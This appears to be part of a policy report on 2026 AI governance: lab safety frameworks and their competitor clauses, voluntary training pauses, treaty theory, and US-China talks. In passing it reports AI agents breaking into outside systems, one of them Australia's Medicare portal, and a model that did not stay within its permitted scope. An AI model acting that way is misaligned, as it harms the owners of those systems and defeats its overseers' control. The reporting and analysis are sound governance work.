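In three of the four cases, the documented reasons are already domestic, so we can conclude that these governments put their own countries first without inferring hidden motives. Inferred motives matter for working out what would change a government's mind. A reliable way to verify Chinese restraint might persuade Washington to accept rules if it resists them because it fears China, but would make no difference if it resists them because of lobbying.

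### The domestic-first case

David Sacks argued on Fox News in September 2026 that the United States could check whether the Soviet Union kept its promises about nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but that with AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He said a country that slowed down anyway would "hand the whole ball game to China".

Trump told CBS, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," and said this would put the United States at an "unbelievable disadvantage".

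The argument is compatible with concern for foreigners. Its supporters can say that an American lead also benefits people in Taiwan or Japan, who would suffer too if an authoritarian state won a decisive advantage. They can add that a government's first duty is to the people who elect and fund it. An American official who accepts a loss for the sake of foreigners gives up other Americans' safety, and the foreigners' own governments may not do the same in return.

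The formal models support part of this, since pausing alone usually takes much more fear of catastrophe than pausing together.

Sacks's point about verification applies to promises between countries. It doesn't count against rules whose benefits don't depend on what China does, such as a duty to report that an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems. Supporters of the domestic-first case often weaken it by applying an argument against slowing down to every safety rule.

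### Would deregulation make the United States safer?

Critics of the domestic-first case also appeal to the national interest, arguing that deregulation harms the country that tries it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* challenges the assumptions that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation greatly slows development, and that the speed gained by deregulating improves security.

The article cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures run only to early 2025, and models with similar test scores may differ more in practice. According to The Conversation, China has a tenth of America's computing power. Much of the article's evidence about regulation comes from environmental rules, which reviews have found to have small effects on competitiveness. The article also claims that such rules "created Tesla and BYD", but omits the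 large subsidies both companies received.

The security argument is better supported. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic reported that foreign actors, some based in China, Russia and Iran, had used its Claude models for hacking, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Five of its case studies involved work that could support biological weapons. Google has reported similar attempts with its Gemini model. So a more capable American model can also strengthen America's adversaries unless its safeguards keep up. The reports show the value of monitoring, which a company under competitive pressure might cut, but they don't show that a law would have prevented the misuse.

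#### If the leader slows, do the followers?

The other reply is that Chinese labs learn from American ones through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in The Conversation, compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water-skier behind it, so if the United States slows down, China does too.

How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Suppose China is six months behind and the United States cuts its pace by half. If China copies nothing, it keeps its full pace and catches up in twelve months. If half of its progress comes from copying, it slows to three quarters of its normal pace and catches up in twenty-four months. If all of its progress comes from copying, it never catches up. Nobody has published a reliable figure for that share, and it could fall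 if an American slowdown pushed Chinese labs to do more of their own research.

The reply weakens the case for racing but doesn't overturn it. A slowdown would give up less of the lead than Trump and Sacks suggest, but it would probably give up some.

If American labs got better at blocking distillation, their lead would last longer, which is what supporters of the domestic-first approach want. But Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow Chinese labs.

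## How do AI labs weigh their own restraint against what rivals do?

AI labs mostly weigh their own restraint against their rivals' progress, and give little attention to whether harm would occur at home or abroad. Anthropic promises to delay a very powerful model for safety reasons only if the company is clearly ahead or its rivals are equally careful. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

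Both labs have still limited their training without waiting for others to do the same. Each paused some training in August 2026, OpenAI paused much more in September, and Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January. These pauses were voluntary, and each company decides when to resume.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic was the first lab to publish a safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), in September 2023. Under version 2.2 (2025), the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

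Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly for models that might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated it in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable. The company left the levels for stronger models largely undefined.

Version 3.0 replaced the promise on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and feared that one company alone could not build the safeguards stronger models would need. It gave the example of protection against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report called "currently not possible".

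The main difficulty in that example is security, more than competition. If nobody can protect a model from the best hackers, the old policy implied that Anthropic should not train a model that needed such protection, whatever its rivals did. The new version removed the promise where keeping it would have meant giving up the most.

### The collective-action argument

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, explains the change as a response to a collective-action problem. The total risk from all labs is what matters to society. If one lab stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to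 prepare for.

In a hypothetical case, two labs are equally likely to be first to build a very powerful system. The careful lab's system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and the careless lab's a 15% risk, so the overall risk is 10%. Pausing would let the careful lab cut its system's risk to 1%, but might make it less likely to be first.

| Careful lab's chance of being first if it pauses | Overall risk |
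|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 9.4% |
| 36% | About 10% |
| 20% | 12.2% |

A pause makes everyone safer if the lab falls only slightly behind its rivals, but less safe if the lab loses most of its chance of competing with them. The argument against one lab pausing alone therefore works for long pauses but is weak for short ones.

The case against pausing also depends on the lab actually being more careful than its rivals, which every lab has a motive to believe. If the lab's own system would carry the same 15% risk as theirs, pausing lowers the overall risk as long as it keeps any chance of being first.

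### What Anthropic plans to do alone

Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarizes both for the four dangers the policy covers.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
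| A model replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same case for well-funded attackers, including any who steal the model |
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and how staff monitor it | Make a strong case that sabotage will not make a later catastrophe much more likely |
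| A model automates or greatly speeds up AI research | Research better security, log all critical development work, and publish reports that an outsider reviews | Make a strong case that no user, insider or model will cause a catastrophe, even if a leading state backs the user |

Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations on known weapons and sabotage even if it acts alone. It makes no such prediction about new weapons and says it can't guarantee the safety of AI advanced enough to automate research, so its unilateral plans are weakest for the dangers most likely to cross borders.

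Anthropic's plans are goals rather than binding commitments, although it reports on them publicly. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic itself judged that it had met this goal.

An agreement could make safety cheaper, as one detail in the recommendations shows. Labs in a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to guard against one another stealing their models, so each could aim its security at attackers outside the regime.

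### When Anthropic promises to wait

Appendix A of the policy contains competitor-contingent commitments, which are promises of restraint that hold only if rivals are in a certain position. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help with research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

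| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for safety | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
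| A close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from the other two. In that situation Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing", and since April the policy has made clear that the company may do so whether or not the text requires it (Anthropic 2026, version history). Anthropic also promises that if a competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

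The close race is the most likely of the three situations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead would be unusual. The promise to match careful competitors is also fragile, because it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every one of them. With five competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence about each, Anthropic would have it for all five only about a third of the time.

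The formal models above help explain why Anthropic promises less in a close race. But people abroad face the combined risk from all the labs, and Anthropic's policy protects them least when several labs are moving fast, which is when that risk is greatest.

The policy makes it harder for executives to use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other labs would create similar risks anyway, it must explain how it compared itself with them, what benefits it expects, and what it did to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the company's risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

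#### Has Anthropic reached the threshold?

In autumn 2026 METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speedup came from the help of AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

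The policy's test of doubled progress sounds similar but differs in two ways. Anthropic counts AI capabilities in general, not only performance on well-specified tasks, and it compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, which may have been higher than last year's.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a news brief written by AI, repeats a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its policy shortly before its shares began trading on 19 November. This is too little evidence to show that the promises in Appendix A now apply.

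### Competitor clauses at other labs

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI set itself four conditions:

- It had to confirm rigorously that the rival's release had really changed the risk.
- It had to acknowledge the change publicly.
- It had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
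- It had to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The condition on overall risk doesn't prevent small increases from adding up across labs. Suppose a careless lab's release creates a 10% yearly chance of a serious attack, and each further lab that relaxes its safeguards adds one percentage point. If four labs do so, the chance rises to 14%, although each could say its own decision didn't "meaningfully" increase it. The requirement to stay more protective than the careless lab limits how far each lab can relax its safeguards, but all four could meet it and still add those four points.

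Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so the clause may not have lasted in this form. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for shared standards so that more cautious labs don't suffer a competitive disadvantage. Such standards would make a clause like this less necessary. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

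In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own use of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Meta's framework of the same month had a similar effect, though it had no clause about competitors. Meta would halt development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model that added nothing to what a rival's published model could already do would presumably not meet that test. Labs revise these documents often (Anthropic issued four new versions between April and July 2026), so the 2025 terms at Google and Meta are evidence of how those labs reasoned then but may not be their current rules.

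### Home, abroad and "the world"

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's November essay distinguishes between victims at home and abroad, so everyone has standing in the cost-benefit sense that effects on them count. Anthropic goes further and says its risk reports will explain whether "benefits to the world" justify the risks of its models.

The test is much less strict than a regulator's analysis, though. Anthropic doesn't have to estimate the benefits or risks in money or lives, or show which countries each would affect. In principle, a new medicine in the United States could outweigh break-ins at foreign ministries without the report naming any of the countries involved.

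Anthropic may also count staying at the frontier as a benefit, since the policy's list of considerations includes the company's mission and its ability to contribute to safety research. Staying there may really benefit the world, but it is easy for a company to overestimate that benefit.

The labs do care about the nationality of whoever builds advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the first objection to a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". OpenAI says it looks at AI development from commercial, national and human perspectives, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe foreigners as rivals in the race and as part of humanity, but hardly ever as particular people whom an American model might harm.

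Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which labs must justify their safety and whether those labs' arguments are good enough. If national regulators do this, it wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Otherwise the argument about leakage would apply to evidence too, because a lab could take a weak safety case to the country with the lowest standards.

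### What the labs paused in 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) intended to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

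OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models in late September after further incidents with its agents, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests.

| Lab | What it held back | For how long |
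|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity | February to June |
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks, by late August |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | From late September, with no end date announced |
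| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Early training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Until safeguards against misuse improve |

None of these pauses depended on a rival doing the same. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind claim that no lab can slow down without regulators' help. The pauses are good evidence against that claim, but they don't show that a lab could sustain a year-long pause.

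Most of the pauses from August onwards followed a failure of the lab's own controls, but Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect its models from theft.

A pause in one activity can leave a lab's business largely intact. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and updates to Fable and Mythos on 9 November. OpenAI may have recovered quickly too. HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* links to a story whose headline announces the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the shelved version. If that is right, the gap was at most about two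 months.

Outsiders also can't check the November delay because, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The best independent reason to believe it is that Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### What six weeks cost

Anthropic also warned investors in that prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but neither company gives a figure.

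Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are so close together, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He also says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its American rivals by three months, six weeks is about half of that lead. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese lab.

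A lab that holds back loses ground mostly to other American companies, and Washington could prevent that loss without China's agreement. If every American lab had to delay by six weeks, they would stay in the same order and lose only some of their lead over China. This is a strong reason for a domestic rule, even if supporters of the domestic-first case are right about China.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, but the 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of Amodei's essay is poor evidence that investors reward restraint. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, linked the rise to the essay in the headline. However, the prospectus had revealed the delay a month earlier, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

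Amodei gives a different reason why restraint may disadvantage a lab less than it appears to. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a lab's good practices attract employees and customers until competitors copy those practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's first one within months, which is some evidence for the effect. Amodei admits that the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds up everyone else.

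### The proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, set out three steps:

1. Labs give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Democratic governments and industry together control the pace of AI development.
3. The United States seeks coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

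Zuckerberg's example shows that a lab can hold back without a common rule, but a government can't rely on every lab to do the same.

The promise on evaluators has been hard to keep. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the labs with letting evaluators in but says they get less access than employees, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. Limited access makes evaluators less able to reveal the hidden progress that can undermine restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

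#### From voluntary steps to law

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. States could set stricter rules in most areas.

Anthropic has set itself a looser speed limit than the one it wants for everyone. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, while the law it recommends would require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own version exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and the company decides which projects qualify.

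OpenAI's essay, which appeared hours later, also proposes limits on AI capabilities that would rise as safety improves. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference is that Amodei would let the law decide when a lab may proceed, while OpenAI would rely on agreement among the labs. OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

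OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. It has started publishing its figures, although competitors could learn from them. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. A shared measure would still be useful, since labs can't make promises about one another's models without some way to compare them.

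#### Would Amodei accept a pause that included China?

Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes labs can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

Only the fear of authoritarian states depends on who else pauses, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's answer would show how much his argument depends on China. If he would refuse even then, a verified agreement with Beijing would not change his mind about a pause, although it could still help with his more modest proposal to slow down.

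Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. Either estimate leaves the United States room for some precautions. Amodei supports three bills that would restrain China in other ways.

### Do conditional promises excuse a race?

Critics say that a promise that depends on every competitor is no promise. Tech Trenches wrote that an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind "never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke commitments people had relied on, which made it harder for labs and governments to trust each other in future. In a follow-up, Mowshowitz calls the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

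The February rewrite wasn't the first time Anthropic retreated from a commitment before it became difficult to keep. In 2023 the company promised to define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model without having done everything it had promised. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

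Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the February changes, replies that the policy never bound Anthropic as tightly as people assumed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't accept similar ones. He thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals that the company can adjust.

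Karnofsky is right about the fine print, but Anthropic also encouraged the stronger reading by calling the document "a public commitment" not to train dangerous models without safeguards. Some people may have relied on that commitment when they took jobs or supported lighter regulation.

His case is stronger on what happened after Anthropic dropped the promise. The company has since delayed models that its policy didn't require it to delay, so flexibility has not ended its restraint. But it is free to stop holding back at any time. It also made those delays while it was among the leaders, and it may behave differently if it falls behind.

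In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI takes a middle position. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other labs will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But about a year before Anthropic rewrote its policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both already made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do.

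## Which shared standards do states and labs accept?

States and labs mostly accept shared standards that require them to give up little. Governments have agreed to meet, compare testing methods and warn each other about serious incidents. The United States and China have not announced any agreement to slow down or hold back a model. The economist Scott Barrett's theory of international agreements explains much of this pattern.

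### Self-enforcing agreements

No court can make a sovereign state join a treaty or comply with one. Barrett therefore looks for self-enforcing agreements, where no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

As an invented example, suppose each of ten identical countries can adopt a safety rule that costs it 10 and prevents harm worth 3 in every one of the ten. No country would adopt the rule alone, because the rule would cost it 10 and save it only 3. Now suppose some of the countries sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the members as a group.

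| Members that adopt the rule | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

Three members would lose by adopting the rule, so they wouldn't adopt it. Four members gain 2 each, and none wants to leave, because the other three would then drop the rule and the leaver would get 0. A fifth member would want to leave, because it gains 5 inside the treaty and 12 outside, where the other four still keep the rule. The stable treaty therefore has four members, and the ten countries together gain 80 out of a possible 200.

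If each rule avoids harm worth 6 in every country instead of 3, the treaty is worthwhile with only two members, and no other country joins. The ten countries together then gain 100 out of a possible 500. Treaties of this kind tend to achieve the smallest share of the possible gain when cooperation would be most valuable.

A treaty can attract all ten countries by requiring less, which is why broad treaties tend to be shallow. For example, every country would accept a rule that costs it 1 and avoids harm worth 3 at home, but it would have adopted that rule without a treaty.

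Trade measures can make a deeper treaty stable. A country that leaves the ten-member treaty gets 27 instead of 20, so it will stay if leaving also costs it more than 7 in lost trade. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 bans its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with nonmembers. Such a ban doesn't deter countries from staying out until enough others have joined, so the protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries with two thirds of world consumption of these chemicals had ratified it.

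A threshold can also keep countries in a treaty. If one country's departure would trigger a disaster for everyone, including itself, it has no reason to leave, as in the weakest-link problem. But countries need to know where the threshold is. In experiments that Barrett ran with Astrid Dannenberg, groups usually avoided disaster when they knew exactly where it was and nearly always failed when they didn't. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it could escape human control, so countries facing that risk look more like the groups that failed.

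Members can also threaten to drop the rule if anyone leaves. Among ten countries this threat is not credible, because each of the remaining nine would give up a gain of 17 to punish one defector. It is credible in the two-country example above, because a country left alone with the rule loses 4 and would be better off dropping it. Reciprocity therefore works better for a deal between the United States and China than for a treaty of 190 states, as long as the two countries can see what each other is doing.

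### Agreements between governments

Governments have signed a good deal on AI since 2023, but very little of it is binding.

| Arrangement | What is binding | What it costs members |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Nothing | Attendance |
| Company commitments at the Seoul summit, 2024 | Nothing | Writing a safety framework, and possibly holding back a model |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Nothing | Staff time for joint tests |
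| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Nothing for national AI policy | Running costs and time |
| G20 Carolina Principles, 2026 | Apparently nothing | Little, for a government that doesn't want AI laws |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | A political promise to talk and to set up the channel | Officials' time, and some embarrassment when an incident occurs |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Nothing in writing | Depends on which decisions it covers |

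The summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The most demanding promise of the series came from companies at the Seoul summit six months later. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, said they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold that each company sets for itself. Nobody can penalise a company that changes its mind, so no government could use the Seoul commitments to stop Anthropic from dropping a similar promise from its own policy in February 2026. The later summits in Paris and New Delhi focused more on investment and access to AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, even though it wasn't binding.

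The network of AI safety institutes connects government testing bodies in nine countries and the EU. They compare methods and test some models jointly, so governments repeat less of each other's work. China isn't a member, and the institutes depend on labs for access to unreleased models.

The United Nations created two bodies in 2025. A panel of 40 scientists summarises evidence without recommending policies, and a Global Dialogue lets governments discuss it. Their main advantage is that they include small countries that have no frontier labs and no seat at most other meetings. Neither body can impose requirements on governments or labs.

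The one binding treaty is a convention on AI that the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, opened for signature in 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it. Countries that ratify it must protect human rights when public bodies use AI, but they may exempt national security and choose how to address the risks from private companies. The treaty is shallow, as Barrett's theory predicts, because the exemptions cover much of what a government would find burdensome.

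The Carolina Principles set a shared standard of regulating AI less. According to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*, the United States and China both signed them at a G20 ministers' meeting shortly before their September talks. The principles discourage AI-specific laws and ask governments to use existing sector rules unless AI raises "novel considerations". That exception is broad enough to allow almost any law on frontier AI, so the principles probably won't stop a government that wants one. But a government reluctant to regulate can cite them as an international standard.

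### The US–China talks

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls that gap remarkable given the pace of AI development.

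At the September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments committed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which match closely. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and Beijing "in November". The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Each government's account of the agreement therefore needs checking against the other's.

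Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear what would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Those details were still unsettled on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian news report.

The channel could still be self-enforcing. If an American lab's research agent broke into a Chinese ministry's systems, as one did with Australia's Medicare portal, Beijing might think the US government had attacked it. A quick warning would cause Washington some embarrassment but could prevent retaliation, so Washington has a selfish reason to call. Beijing would have the same reason if a Chinese lab's agent broke into an American system. But a warning by phone works only if the other side answers, and in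 February 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. The memorandum may matter more than the AI channel if an AI incident first looks like a military attack.

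Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* examines earlier arrangements between the two countries, including long-running talks on safety at sea. They conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides benefit. An incident channel is narrow and useful to both, but regularity is the weak point because the September texts give a date for only one further exchange.

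#### November: the speech and the Shenzhen meeting

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the next US-China summit to bring an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Exchanging testing methods would help people in other countries if Chinese and American labs then detected more of their models' dangerous capabilities, but it would not oblige either country to act on a bad result.

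Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always remains under human control. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, although he also called for care. He was warmer towards regulation afterwards. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and announced "joint guardrails" with little detail.

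The most specific result was reported the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xi's public remarks support the general idea of human control but do not confirm a military rule.

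Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. If humans must take part in any military decision, a missile defence system could not fire on its own in the seconds before an impact. If the rule covers only major actions, it might permit that system and fleets of autonomous drones. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained which operations count as major, how much human participation is enough, or who would monitor compliance.

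The narrow reading requires almost no change from either armed force, since commanders presumably approve major operations already. It also fits American plans better. In September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, which would make little sense if humans had to take part in every decision.

Even the narrow rule may be easier to satisfy than it sounds, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is technically involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits keep certain decisions in human hands.

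In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a better precedent by affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation was also non-binding, but it appeared in writing and covered one identifiable decision.

The US and China remained rivals throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which helps explain why both sides could accept it.

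People elsewhere get little direct benefit from these talks. The incident channel is bilateral, so if it had existed in June 2026, Australia would have learned nothing from it about the breach of its Medicare portal. If the channel prevented a war, people elsewhere would benefit indirectly, perhaps a great deal.

### Testing the Brussels effect

Rules can also spread without an agreement. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues that a jurisdiction's rules spread through the market when five conditions are met: the market is large, the regulator can enforce its rules, the rules are stricter than those elsewhere, customers cannot move away, and companies find it costly to make a separate version for each region.

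Europe has a large market, and its consumers won't move elsewhere. But AI may not meet the condition that separate regional versions are expensive to make. A safety test on a shared model protects users everywhere, but a lab can easily vary features, labels and release dates by region.

#### One framework for two laws

The best test so far is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It serves as both the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the company's measures under the EU Code of Practice.

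OpenAI's document combines California's rules with the EU's. It defines severe harm partly by California's thresholds for deaths and damage. Its four types of risk are the ones the EU Code singles out: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation. OpenAI left out the EU's condition that the harm must affect the Union market, so its definition includes harm outside the EU, such as a death in Jakarta, even in the summary it publishes for Europe.

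In the document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It would normally deploy the same model in Brazil as in Europe and California, so if it keeps that promise, a user in Brazil benefits from European and Californian law. This is the Brussels effect as Bradford describes it, except that California contributes about as much as the EU.

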